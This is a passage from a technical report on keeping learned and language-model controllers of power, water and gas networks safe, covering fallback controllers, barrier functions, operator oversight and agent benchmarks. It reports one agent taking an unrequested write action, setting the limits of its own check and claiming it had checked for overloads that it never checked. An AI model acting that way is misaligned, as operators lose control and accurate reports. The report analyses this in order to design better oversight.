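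The N-1 rule is the largest omission. The tests of the hard-constrained method included changes to single lines, but they show only that it can repair a dispatch for a grid already missing one line, not that the repaired dispatch would survive losing another. The reserve requirement of Chen, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck covers part of the rule by holding back enough capacity to replace the largest generator, but it does not check whether the lines can deliver that power.

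In the DC model, a designer can add the rule and keep the feasible set convex, because the flow on a line after an outage is a linear function of the dispatch. The difficulty is the number of limits. The 300-bus grid has 411 lines, which gives 411 × 410, or 168,510, combinations of a lost line and a remaining one. Liu and colleagues leave such limits to future work, as do Chen, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck.

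All of these results come from simulation, mostly on the public test grids that an engineering task force published as *The Power Grid Library for Benchmarking AC Optimal Power Flow Algorithms* (2019). On a real grid, a repair needs a safety margin, because projection usually reduces the flow on an overloaded line exactly to the limit.

The system should then run the full check, including the N-1 rule, on the repaired dispatch before sending any commands. If the check rejects it or the program finds no repair, a fallback controller or the operator has to take over. The system should also record the size of the repair. A change of 5 megawatts may reflect an ordinary prediction error, but a change of 500 megawatts suggests that the model is working outside the conditions it was trained for, even if the repaired dispatch passes every test.

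## Falling back to a simpler controller or to the operator

If a system rejects a proposal and cannot repair it, something still has to run the network, because customers keep using electricity, water and gas. The system can hand control to a fallback controller or to the operator. Both need time to act, so the handover has to happen before the network reaches a limit.

### The Simplex design

The best-known design for such a handover comes from work on industrial control. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) describe a factory that never installed an improvement that had worked in a pilot plant. The last attempt to change the control software had stopped production, and the line manager did not want to risk another stoppage. The paper's Simplex architecture lets engineers replace control software on running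 equipment and limits the damage if the new software is faulty.

The design has three parts. An advanced controller runs the equipment most of the time. A simpler controller performs less well, but it can keep the equipment safe, and engineers understand it well enough to trust it. A switch transfers control to the simpler controller while it can still return the equipment to safe operation.

Sha and his co-authors demonstrated the idea on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a computer keeps balancing it. They invited audience members to rewrite the control software while it ran and to insert any bugs they liked. According to their report, the changes could improve the control but not make it worse. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, describes the aim as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

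Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a program that sorts a list. A fast, unverified program sorts the list first, and a short test checks whether the items are in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow but verified program sorts the list instead. Control commands are harder to test because it may be impossible to tell whether a command is correct. Sha's switch therefore rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts the rest, even though they may not be correct.

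That rule suits a learned model because engineers can apply it without knowing how the model selected its action. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example from live operation. Its main flight control software is complex and was new when the aircraft was introduced, while its secondary controller uses control laws that Boeing first developed for the 747. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller can stabilise it.

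In the research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose the same design for systems that contain language models and other large neural networks. The system would reject or change a single action in response to a minor violation, and switch controllers only for more serious problems.

### When to switch

A system can be within all its limits even when no controller can keep it there. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of a car moving at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall, which has not hit anything but cannot brake in time. Engineers therefore look for the recoverable states, those from which the fallback controller can keep the system within its limits indefinitely.

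Write x for the present state, u for the proposal and R for the set of recoverable states. Let Reach(x, u) contain every state that the system could enter before the next check if it carries out the proposal. The advanced controller may act only if

Reach(x, u) ⊆ R,

which means that every one of those states is recoverable. Otherwise the fallback controller takes over at once.

This rule keeps the system safe if it starts in a recoverable state, because at each check either the proposal leaves it in a recoverable state or the fallback controller takes over from one. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) uses a slightly looser condition. The system must stay out of unsafe states until the next check and be in a recoverable state at that check. This is sufficient because the switch can act again then.

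The set R depends on the fallback controller and its equipment. A car with better brakes can get closer to the wall and still recover, and a utility with a faster backup pump can let a tank run lower before switching to the fallback.

### A water tank

Suppose a learned model controls the main pumps that fill a town's water tank. The water level must stay above 1.0 metre, and demand lowers it by 0.02 metres a minute when the main pumps are off. The switch reads the level every 15 minutes, and the backup pump needs 10 minutes to start delivering water. Once running, the backup pump supplies at least as much as the town uses.

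While the backup pump starts, the level drops by 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 metres, so the tank is recoverable only above 1.2 metres. Between two readings it can drop by another 15 × 0.02 = 0.3 metres. The switch must therefore act when it reads a level of

1.0 + (15 + 10) × 0.02 = 1.5 metres

or less. If the reading is 1.51 metres, the model may continue. The next reading could then be 1.21 metres, and the switch would start the backup pump. The level would bottom out at 1.01.

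According to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), designers commonly set the threshold this way, shrinking the recoverable set by the most the state can change between two checks. Checking more often lets the model use more of the tank. If the switch read the level every minute, the threshold could be 1.0 + 11 × 0.02 = 1.22 metres.

Now suppose that a main bursts just after the switch has read a level slightly above 1.5 metres, and the fall increases to 0.05 metres a minute. By the next reading the level has dropped by 0.75 metres, and it drops by another 0.5 while the backup pump starts. It reaches

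1.5 − 25 × 0.05 = 0.25 metres.

The switch and the pump have both worked as designed, but the assumed rate of fall was wrong. At 0.05 metres a minute, the threshold would have to be 2.25 metres. Even that might not be enough, because the backup pump also has to keep up with the leak. If it can add only 0.03 metres a minute, the level will keep falling by 0.02 metres a minute after the pump starts, and no threshold can protect the tank indefinitely.

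Physical damage can change how equipment responds, so that the system can no longer recover from some states the designers considered recoverable. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) addresses this weakness of the original Simplex design by adding a monitor that estimates how far the equipment's behaviour departs from the model. If the departure is too large, the fallback controller takes over, even if the system is still well within the original threshold. The fallback controller can also tolerate damage up to a known size.

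Such a monitor could compare tank levels a minute apart and detect a drop of 0.05 metres instead of 0.02. But if the main burst when the level was 1.3 metres, the level would fall to 0.8 even if the backup pump started immediately. The utility also needs enough water in reserve for the largest burst it wants to survive. Wang and colleagues assume that sensors and actuators work, so their guarantee doesn't cover a stuck level gauge or a pump that fails to start.

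### A neural network with a conventional fallback

Damare and colleagues applied the Simplex design to a microgrid, a small electricity network that can run separately from the main grid. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning controls the voltage at an inverter, the device that connects solar panels to the network. The fallback is a droop controller, a long-established type that adjusts frequency and voltage in proportion to changes in power.

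A barrier certificate identifies states from which the droop controller is safe. It is a function h(x) that is negative in every unsafe state. Its rate of change under the droop controller satisfies an inequality that prevents h from falling below zero. If the system starts where h is positive, the droop controller therefore keeps it safe, at least in the mathematical model.

At each check, the switch estimates the value of h one interval ahead from its present value and rates of change. Write ĥ for this estimate and λ for the largest error it could contain. The droop controller takes over if

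ĥ(x, u) − λ ≤ 0.

The simpler controller also takes over if the system is so close to an operating limit that the fastest possible change could carry it past the limit before the next check. The difficult mathematics is done in advance, so switching needs little computing power.

Damare and colleagues tested the design in RTDS, a real-time simulator of power systems. They report that the design remained safe even when attacks manipulated the neural network, and that the switch was not overly cautious. The simulated microgrids had at most three energy sources, and a network with many more would be harder to analyse.

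The switch also needs a rule for handing control back. In the tank, if the model could resume as soon as the level rose to 1.51 metres, the backup pump might start and stop repeatedly. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the fallback controller to stay in control for a minimum time, because rapid alternation can make a system unstable even when each controller is stable alone. Damare and colleagues hand control back only if another switch to the fallback is unlikely to be needed for several intervals. A water utility that wanted at least an hour between switches could wait until the level reached 1.5 + 60 × 0.02 = 2.7 metres.

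### Control barrier functions

The Simplex design replaces the advanced controller completely. A control barrier function can limit it gradually. This is a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, and for which at least one permitted action always satisfies

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h,

where α is a positive constant. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. At the edge it may not fall at all. If a proposal breaks the inequality, a safety filter replaces it with the closest action that satisfies it, much as projection repairs a dispatch.

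Suppose the speed of the main pumps at the tank can change immediately. Let h be the level minus 1.0 metre, and set α to 0.05 per minute. The level may then fall by at most 0.05 metres a minute when it is at 2.0 metres, 0.02 at 1.4 metres and 0.01 at 1.2 metres. If the model proposes a pump speed that would let the level fall by 0.02 metres a minute at 1.2 metres, the filter speeds up the pumps until the level falls by only 0.01.

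The barrier certificate in the microgrid uses the same inequality, but for the actions of one fixed controller. A control barrier function only requires that every state have some action that satisfies the inequality, so a designer can use it to correct proposed actions or to decide when a Simplex system should switch controllers.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies control barrier functions to an F-16 jet, using a filter that blends commands from a desired controller, which can be a person or an AI system, with those from a backup controller. Well inside the safe region, the aircraft follows the desired controller. The backup controller's share grows as the aircraft approaches the edge, where the backup controller has full control.

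Gradual correction has drawbacks. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that safety filters can chatter, making rapid back-and-forth corrections, and that blended control is hard to certify. It recommends the Simplex design where computing power is limited. Gradual correction also does not help with switching actions, because a line is either open or closed.

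### Keeping the fallback ready

A Simplex system is safe only if its fallback controller and its switch both work. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design protects the equipment only against faults in the advanced controller. If the advanced controller, the fallback and the switch all run on one computer and it crashes, the fallback fails too.

In 1995, Sha and colleagues took some precautions to keep faults in the advanced controller from affecting the fallback software. The fallback handles the advanced controller's communication with the equipment, so it can block that controller's commands. It can also have priority on the processor, so that an advanced controller stuck in a loop does not use up the computing time the fallback needs. Faults in measurements or assumptions that the two controllers share can still affect both.

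A fallback controller can also cause a sudden change in output if it starts running only when it takes over. For example, if a generator is running at 180 megawatts and the controller starts with a stored value of 120, it could immediately command a 60-megawatt reduction and create a new problem. In the original Simplex design, a replacement program first receives live data and computes its outputs without controlling anything, and it takes over only after those outputs have settled. A utility could keep its fallback controller running in the background in the same way.

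The fallback must also be able to act without waiting for a long calculation. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* describes systems that test a sequence of commands at run time and use a stored safe sequence if the test takes too long. But a stored sequence is known to be safe only in the states for which engineers tested it.

### Why no default action is always safe

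Designers often choose a default action for a veto or a lost connection because it seems harmless. A train or a lorry can usually stop, but an aeroplane in flight can't, so *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* suggests a circular holding pattern as its safe state. Utilities are more like aeroplanes, because demand continues whatever the controller does.

Doing nothing is safe if the network is within its limits and conditions are steady, but it cannot relieve a line that is already overloaded.

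Keeping the last setting avoids a sudden change, but it can drain a battery or tank. If the last command told a battery to supply 10 megawatts and it has 5 megawatt-hours left, it will be empty in 30 minutes, and the network will then lose 10 megawatts. Keeping the last setting can also make a tank overflow if the last command was to fill it.

Falling back to a familiar schedule can fail if the system isn't in its normal state at the start. For example, a water utility might switch off its pumps from 17:00 to 20:00, when electricity is expensive. If the tank is at 3 metres at 17:00 and falls at the usual 1.2 metres an hour, it runs dry at 19:30. Even a schedule that normally leaves an hour of water to spare can fail if firefighters used the tank that afternoon.

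The system can choose better by applying the switching condition to each available default. It calculates whether the network would stay within its limits under that default until someone else can act, and picks one that passes. If none passes, the system has waited too long and can only limit the damage, for example by disconnecting some customers in a controlled way.

### Data-centre cooling in 2018

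Google has used a learned model with several of these safeguards in live data centres, though not in a utility. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes DeepMind's system for controlling the cooling equipment. Every five minutes, neural networks in the cloud received readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how possible actions would affect energy use. The system discarded low-confidence actions and chose one that met safety limits set by the data centre's operators.

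The local control system then tested the command against its own limits before carrying it out. If the AI violated the safety constraints anyway, the system automatically made a smooth transition to a neutral state. Operators could leave AI control at any time, and conventional rules on site would take over.

The arrangement resembles the Simplex design, but a Simplex switch has to act before a violation. As Gamble and Gao describe it, the automatic move to the neutral state came after one. They do not describe calculating which states the local rules could recover from. Testing each command in advance may have made violations rare, but Gamble and Gao give no figures for vetoes or moves to the neutral state.

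By DeepMind's own figures, cooling efficiency was about 12% better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30% better after nine months. DeepMind had deliberately kept the system within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings.

From 2016, an earlier version of the system only made recommendations, which the data centre's operators vetted and carried out. They reported that this took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether the system could achieve similar savings without it. DeepMind responded by having the system carry out each action itself, and left the operators in charge of the limits and the override.

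### The operator as fallback

NERC holds that the operator should have the final input. ERCOT likewise presents machine learning as decision support, with recommendations that help operators make faster and better-informed decisions at critical moments. RTE's researchers argue in *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* that only people can currently provide the coordination, responsibility and accountability that a large grid requires.

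These are good reasons to leave a person in charge, but that person may still miss a bad proposal. Sha lists human operators among the components that engineers cannot verify, and gives the example of a hospital pump that lets patients request their own painkillers. The pump as a whole has to be safe even if the patient presses the button too often. A rule-based check can similarly protect a power network from an operator's mistake.

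An operator also doesn't meet the requirements for a Simplex fallback, because nobody can state exactly how long a person will take or from which states that person will recover. A designer can only make an allowance. Suppose the backup pump in the tank example no longer starts automatically, and an operator needs 20 minutes to notice the alarm, understand it and start the pump. The threshold rises to

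1.0 + (15 + 20 + 10) × 0.02 = 1.9 metres.

If the operator first has to deal with five other alarms that take four minutes each, the required threshold rises to 2.3 metres. A burst main makes such a queue more likely, since it can trigger alarms for pressure, flow and several tanks at once. With the threshold at 1.9 metres and the level falling by 0.05 metres a minute, the tank would be empty after 38 minutes, seven minutes before the pump delivered any water.

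Operators in many control rooms already have little attention to spare. The RTE researchers describe operators who watch dozens of screens and receive a lot of information but little guidance on what to do about it. It is usually better for the learned model to hand over to a fallback controller first than directly to a person. If the fallback controller can hold the network steady for half an hour, the operator has time to work out the cause of the problem.

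### Automation bias and lost skills

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendations without enough scrutiny, or to overlook a problem because the system has not reported it. The RTE researchers explain how this could happen in a control room. People make most familiar decisions by quick intuition and turn to slower reasoning when something looks unusual. An expert can become overconfident and miss the unusual detail. The first recommendation on the screen can also anchor the operator, who then gives more attention to evidence that supports it.

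They regard over-reliance and loss of skill as two of the most damaging risks for control rooms. They base this view on psychology and on experience with automation in other fields, and their paper does not measure how often grid operators accept bad advice. ERCOT's hope for faster decisions at critical moments also needs testing, because quick acceptance can mean either that the advice was clear or that nobody examined it.

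*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to study the question. The researchers, at a US national laboratory, added a machine-learning assistant to a simulation of contingency analysis, the study of what happens if equipment fails, and measured trust and workload. They report lessons from one pilot participant. One person's session can help improve the method and the tool, but it is weak evidence of how often operators in general would approve a dangerous action.

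A utility could measure how often operators accept wrong recommendations by mixing some with correct ones in its training simulator. The same operators should also solve comparable problems without the tool, because they make mistakes without it too. By the usual rule of thumb, a crew would have to reject 30 wrong recommendations in a row to show that it accepts fewer than 10% of them. Even then, the test would probably underestimate how often operators accept errors in normal operation, because people who see several errors in an afternoon grow suspicious, whereas on the job they might not see one for months.

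Operators' loss of skill takes longer to appear. If an operator used to make 1,000 switching decisions a year and the model now handles 950 of them, the operator gets a twentieth of the practice, and the 50 decisions that remain are likely to be the hardest. The RTE researchers argue that operators of automated systems need more skill than before, and recommend regular training and manual problem-solving. They also note that learning to run an unfamiliar system can take months, so a utility cannot rebuild lost expertise during an emergency.

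Operators could choose an action before the screen shows the model's proposal. This keeps them in practice and stops them from anchoring on the proposal, but it takes as long as working without the model. A utility could do this for a sample of decisions and keep the full benefit of the model for the rest.

### What an operator needs to judge a veto

A message such as "Proposal rejected: line 7 at 1.04" gives the reason for a veto but not enough information to judge it. Suppose the model proposed opening line 12 because line 3 was already 10% over its limit. The operator needs to know that line 3 will disconnect in nine minutes if nothing changes, and what would then happen to the network. A brief 4% overload on line 7 may be less risky than losing line 3.

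The operator also needs to know whether the limit on line 7 is permanent or allows a short overload, how old the readings are, and which alternatives the system has tested. If the system has already simulated reducing a nearby generator's output, the result should be on the same screen. An operator who has to rerun that simulation could lose half of the nine minutes.

If the utility has ranked its rules, permission to override a veto should depend on the rank of the rule that triggered it. For example, the button an operator uses to accept a slightly low voltage should not also release an interlock that protects a crew.

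The operator's judgement adds little if it relies on the same information as the check. For example, both may use the same wrong limit for line 7. Calling the crew at the substation or reading a separate meter can reveal an error that neither the model nor the check could detect.

The operator needs still more information at a handover, because the model has been running the network until then. The screen should list the model's recent actions, any commands still in progress and the time left before the next limit. The RTE researchers note that switching is quick but that starting up a power station can take a few hours. An operator who doesn't know that a station is already starting may order a second one to start.

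### When decisions come too fast

Approval also requires enough time for each decision. Suppose a learned model makes one proposal every five minutes for each of three areas, and a proper examination takes four minutes. The operator receives 12 minutes of work every five minutes and can examine at most five proposals in 12, even with no other duties. If the operator catches 90% of the bad proposals among those and approves the rest unread, the approval step catches

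0.9 × 5/12 = 37.5%

of all bad proposals. The log would still show that a person had approved every action.

The utility could instead veto any proposal that nobody has examined. This prevents blind approval, but it discards more than half of the proposals, including useful ones, and leaves those decisions to the fallback controller. A shorter examination doesn't solve the problem if it only means looking at the green tick from the automatic check.

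Some researchers want to put learned models much closer to the equipment, where there is even less time to make a decision. PNNL (2024), the laboratory where Wenskovitch and colleagues work, quotes a researcher who expects machine learning in local controllers to make "instant local decision-making" feasible. Decisions made that quickly would leave no time for a person to approve each one.

People can still decide in advance what such a controller may do. In Google's data centres, operators set the limits within which the system chose its actions. An electricity utility could let a model adjust a battery by up to 5 megawatts without approval, require approval for larger changes and let only staff operate circuit breakers. Engineers would also have to test the combined effect of small changes, because 40 batteries each adjusted by 5 megawatts in the same minute could add up to a change of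 200 megawatts.

Operators can also review a sample of actions afterwards, as Swissgrid's operators do with its autopilot for reserves. A review can lead to tighter limits or a better model, but it comes too late to stop the action. For decisions that take effect within seconds, the automatic check and the fallback controller have to prevent harm by themselves.

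## Language-model agents with solver and rule checks

Language-model agents are too slow for decisions that take effect within a second or two. In two of the experiments below, they took about 6 to 30 seconds per problem. Researchers therefore give them tasks that allow more time, such as clearing overloads, correcting voltages or finding the most damaging outages. All the results in this section come from simulations or test problems. Trashchenkov (2026), in *Power Systems Agent Benchmark*, describes work on such agents in power engineering as almost entirely experimental.

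### What a language model changes

Malik's controller picks its action from a fixed list, so it can't propose opening a line that doesn't exist. A language model writes its proposal one word or fragment at a time, based on what is likely to follow the text so far, and this process doesn't check the text against the grid. The model can therefore write "open line 74" for a grid with 59 lines, or give a voltage that no program has calculated, in a sentence that reads as well as a correct one.

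Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, a tutorial, give a textbook example. They asked GPT-4o for the combined power of three loads. It correctly gave 900 watts of active power and 913.2 volt-amperes of apparent power, but put the reactive power at 100 vars. The other two figures imply

√(913.2² − 900²) = 154.7 vars.

The model's answers contradicted each other, but a reader would have to do the calculation to notice.

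An agent puts the language model in a loop. The model writes a command, an ordinary program runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next command. One mistake can therefore affect every later step.

The best figures on how much a language model's actions vary when it repeats a task come from aviation. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) gave 12 models 73 emergency tasks in a simulated cockpit and ran each task three times. In 268 of the 876 combinations of model and task (31%), the model succeeded on some runs and failed on others. Two models each succeeded in about 59% of their runs, but one completed 51% of the tasks on all three attempts and the other only 42.5%. A utility that tests each task only once would not see this difference.

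### The model plans and the solver calculates

Rojas and colleagues propose a strict division of work. The language model interprets the request, chooses the steps and explains the result. A conventional solver does the arithmetic, and a separate test must pass before the system reports any number.

Rojas and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 with and without a solver on 40 variations of a 118-bus grid. Without the solver, the model's line flows were wrong by 99 megawatts on average. Its voltages were within 1% of the correct values on average and would have looked plausible. With the solver, the average error in the flows fell to 0.0025 megawatts. As the researchers point out, this is expected when a solver does the calculation. The experiment mainly shows that the model passed the problem to the solver and copied the answer back correctly.

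Errors can still enter during that translation. If the model types a demand of 12 megawatts instead of 120, the solver will return accurate flows for the wrong grid. In *VeraGrid-Agent* (2026), the language model writes the solver's input file, and the solver returns only a table of contents for its results. The model then looks up the lines it needs, so a reader can trace each reported value to a line of output, but someone still has to compare the input file with the original request. *PowerBench* (2026) found that many failures occurred even after the agent had obtained the evidence it needed.

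The tutorial also separates read tools, which fetch a forecast or run a study, from write tools, which change a schedule or send a control command. *PowerDAG* (2026) uses a similar distinction in its scoring. An agent may make unnecessary read calls and still pass, but an unnecessary write call counts as a failure.

Some designs give the model more freedom. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that writes Python programs to fetch files, run stability studies and then redispatch generation in further power flow studies. An allow-list can cover a command such as "open line 12", but determining everything a newly written program might do is much harder.

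### Grid-Agent

Zhang, Saber and colleagues (2025), in *Grid-Agent*, divide the job of correcting a faulty grid state among five components, which they call agents.

The Topology Agent reads the network data and lists the violations: voltages outside their range, overloaded lines and buses without supply. The Planner, a language model, receives this list together with the available actions and their limits. Its instructions are to try switching first, then batteries, and to cut customers' demand only as a last resort. It must answer with a list of commands in a fixed format. For a large grid, the system summarises the healthy areas and describes in detail only the violations and the controllable equipment nearby.

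The Executor tests whether each command is well formed and whether the power flow would still converge, then applies the commands to a sandbox, a simulated copy of the network. The Validator runs a new power flow on the copy and checks for remaining and new violations. If the plan has solved the problem, the process ends. If it has not improved the grid, the system restores the copy to its earlier state and the Planner generates another plan. Finally, the Summarizer writes an explanation and stores the case as possible training data.

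The text describes this undoing of failed plans as a guarantee of steady progress, but the printed algorithm omits it, so a system built from the algorithm would lack that protection. Each round starts from the copy left by the previous plan, even if that plan made the grid worse. After the maximum number of rounds, the algorithm returns the copy even if violations remain.

The power flow and the comparison with limits are deterministic. The paper calls the Validator an agent but doesn't say clearly whether a language model has any part in its verdict. The order of preference among actions appears only in the Planner's instructions, so following it depends on the language model. A plan that cuts demand when a switch would have been enough can still pass the power flow. A language model also writes the final explanation, and validating the plan does not test whether that explanation is true.

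Zhang, Saber and colleagues tested the system on three standard networks: a 30-bus transmission grid, a small European medium-voltage grid and a 69-bus distribution grid. The cases ranged from a few overloads to 29 simultaneous violations, and in two of them a fault had cut off part of the network.

| Language model in Grid-Agent | Cases fully resolved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% |
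| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 44% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash took less than six seconds on average, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took more than 16 seconds. The paper does not report how many runs the percentages are based on. It claims an advantage over traditional methods, but its experiments compare only language models, and it leaves the comparison with an optimisation program to future work. A conventional program might have solved the same cases faster or with less disruption.

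The task is also easier than real-time operation because the Planner can choose the bus where it places a battery, whereas operators facing an overload normally have to work with the batteries already installed.

Repeated planning creates another risk if the check is imperfect. Suppose that in a difficult situation 95% of a model's proposals are harmful, and that the check misses 5% of harmful proposals and wrongly vetoes 10% of harmless ones. With a single attempt, the chance of carrying out a harmful action is 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75%. If the system keeps asking until the check accepts something, the chance becomes

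(0.95 × 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 51%.

The figures are invented, and the formula assumes the attempts are independent. But the example shows why a utility should limit attempts and switch to a fallback controller after several vetoes.

### GridDebugAgent

The tutorial by Rojas and colleagues includes a similar system, GridDebugAgent, which applies rules before the language model starts. An ordinary program collects measurements from the simulated network and classifies the fault, for example as an overload or a power flow that does not converge. These rules diagnose the problem but don't veto actions. GPT-4o then requests more data, changes the network, runs a power flow and checks for remaining violations. It may repeat these steps until the network is within its limits or it has used 50 iterations.

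Rojas and colleagues ran 13 cases on each of three grids. They scored each repair by recalculating the power flow on the final network, so a false claim of success by the agent could not raise its score.

| GridDebugAgent test | Fully repaired | Violations before | Violations after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-bus grid | 8 of 13 | 48 | 8 |
| 30-bus grid | 6 of 13 | 128 | 67 |
| 57-bus grid | 3 of 13 | 321 | 162 |

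The agent repaired 17 of 39 cases and reduced the number of violations by 52%. The same language model without tools repaired three cases, but it had only one attempt, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the solver and how much from repeated attempts. The agent needed more tool calls on larger grids, and often ran out of iterations.

One published example shows how much of the checking depends on the language model. A user asks the agent to disconnect a line and report any voltage violations or overloads. The agent disconnects the line, runs a power flow and finds two voltages above the 1.05 limit. It then lowers the voltage settings of two generators, checks the voltages again and reports that it has repaired the network.

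The user had asked only for a report after the disconnection. The printed tool calls also include no check for overloads, although the final message states that the network is within its limits. The agent set the voltage limits itself when it called the checking tool. If it had entered 1.10 instead of 1.05, the tool would have calculated correctly and still found no violation. For a live system, the utility would have to store the limits outside the agent's control and run every check automatically after each proposed change.

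The agent's explanation may also be wrong. It attributes the voltages of 1.07 and 1.09 to the disconnected line, but another example in the tutorial shows the same values at the same two bus numbers on the 14-bus grid with every line in service. If both examples use that grid, the voltages were already high before the line was disconnected.

### Task success in 2026

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could find dangerous outages. A simulated 39-bus grid had 46 lines and transformers, which gives 1,035 possible pairs. The agents had to find the 20 pairs whose loss would cause the worst overloads, but could simulate only 80 pairs. A hidden program calculated the correct answer and gave full credit only for pairs that the agent had both simulated and submitted.

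| Method in Mylonas and colleagues' test | Pairs simulated | Share of worst 20 found | Share found and submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank pairs by present loading | 80 | 51.9% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 80 | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| Random choice | 80 | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| Command-R | 19 | 13.1% | 1.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 28 | 1.3% | 1.3% |

The best method was a short script that simulated the pairs whose lines were already carrying the most power. Every language model could get the same ranking from a tool, so GPT-5.5 could have matched the script by simulating the first 80 pairs on the list, but it chose its own steps and did worse. None of the language models tried to reduce the danger by changing generation, although they had a tool for it.

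The test used the linear DC model and only eight operating conditions, so it doesn't rank the models reliably. An incomplete search still matters in practice, because if an agent overlooks a dangerous outage and reports that the grid is secure, the check may have no proposed action to block.

Agents did better on a narrower task. In *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026), they had to repair a simulation model of a solar plant that failed all eight of its quality tests. They could change four control settings in at most five rounds. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 repaired the model in all ten runs, and Haiku 4.5 in nine. The benchmark separately scores whether agents made only permitted changes, because an unauthorised edit can also make the plant appear to work.

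Ten successes in ten runs are limited evidence. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) gives the 95% lower confidence bound on the true success rate after n runs without a failure as 0.05^(1/n), which is about 74% for ten runs. The paper warns that such bounds apply to the benchmark under the tested conditions and not to live operation.

Trashchenkov's benchmark covers 41 kinds of engineering problem, from calculating fault currents to scheduling generators. GPT-5.5, running in the coding agent Codex, averaged 0.973 out of 1 on the published problems and 0.995 on newly generated ones. The problems are small, and the agents did not have to operate professional simulation software. Scores also varied widely with the program used to run the language model, and GLM-4.6 scored 0.78 in one and 0.44 in another.

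Adding agents seems to help less than adding tools. *RestoreBench* (2026) tested seven language models on power-flow calculations that failed to converge. Models with tools generally did better than plain chatbots, but dividing the work among several agents often raised the cost without consistently improving the results. Each configuration ran only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

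### Three kinds of error

Malformed commands, such as those naming equipment that doesn't exist, are the easiest errors to stop because a format check can reject them before any simulation. In the tests by Mylonas and colleagues, the program between the agent and the simulator had to convert about 51 incorrectly formatted entries per run for Command-R. Converting an entry is safe only if it has one possible meaning. For control commands, rejecting the entry and asking again is safer.

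A well-formed command can still break a limit, and detecting this requires a power flow or another calculation suited to the task. For example, some agents in Trashchenkov's tests produced battery schedules that exceeded the permitted state of charge. Every entry in such a schedule could be a valid number, so a check has to add up the energy over time to find the violation.

The remaining error is a permitted command that does not match the operator's request. Suppose an operator asks the agent to relieve line 3 without disconnecting any customers. The agent cuts 20 megawatts of demand, which brings every line within its limit. If the rules allow demand cuts during an overload, the command will pass both the format check and the power-flow check.

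An action that does not match the operator's request can still pass the check, because the check receives the state of the network, s, and the proposed action, a, but not the request. Its result, C(s, a), is therefore the same whatever the operator asked for. Stricter limits or a more accurate simulation would not change this. For example, GridDebugAgent made an unrequested change to the generators that would pass a voltage check, because the new settings satisfied the voltage limits.

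A utility can turn part of the goal into rules. For a request to report violations, the system can withhold all write tools. For the request about line 3, the operator could select "maximum loading 90%" and "no demand cuts" on a form, and the check could test both. If the language model fills in the form from the operator's sentence, it may misread the request again, so the operator should confirm the fields before the agent starts. The check still covers only the goals written down as rules.

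### Does the check answer the official concern?

CISA and its partners advise against using language models for safety decisions because the models can fabricate plausible information. A deterministic check partly addresses this concern. If the language model can only submit proposals, and a separate program tests each one against the utility's data and limits, an invented line number or voltage should not reach the equipment.

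But an agent can make safety decisions before it submits anything, such as choosing which outages to study, deciding that an alarm needs no response or telling the operator that the grid is secure. GPT-5.5 missed 70% of the worst outages in the test by Mylonas and colleagues, and a check that examines only control commands would not have detected this. To address the agencies' concern, a fixed program would have to run the required safety studies whatever the agent chose. The agent could still propose remedies or explain the results.

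A year before the official advice, Choi and colleagues proposed testing a language model's answers on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid that receives live data. They also called for human oversight. A person is better able than a power-flow calculation to detect an action that does not match the request, provided the screen shows both and there is enough time to compare them.

The checking program also needs independent testing. In one of Trashchenkov's problems, three agents had to locate a fault from indicator readings and customer complaints. All three correctly named the same section of the network, but the program marked them wrong because it had placed one point on the wrong side of the fault. Its self-test missed the error because the reference solution used the same code.

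## Water and gas networks

Water and gas utilities can draw on storage, whereas an electricity grid has to match production to demand from second to second. A town's tanks may hold several hours' supply, and a long pipeline contains enough compressed gas to cover a temporary shortfall. The rule-based check therefore often has minutes or hours to simulate a model's proposal. Storage can also delay the effects of a mistake. A tank may run dry hours after a pump should have started, and an overdose of chlorine can travel so far before it reaches a sensor that some customers have already drunk the water.

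### Pump scheduling

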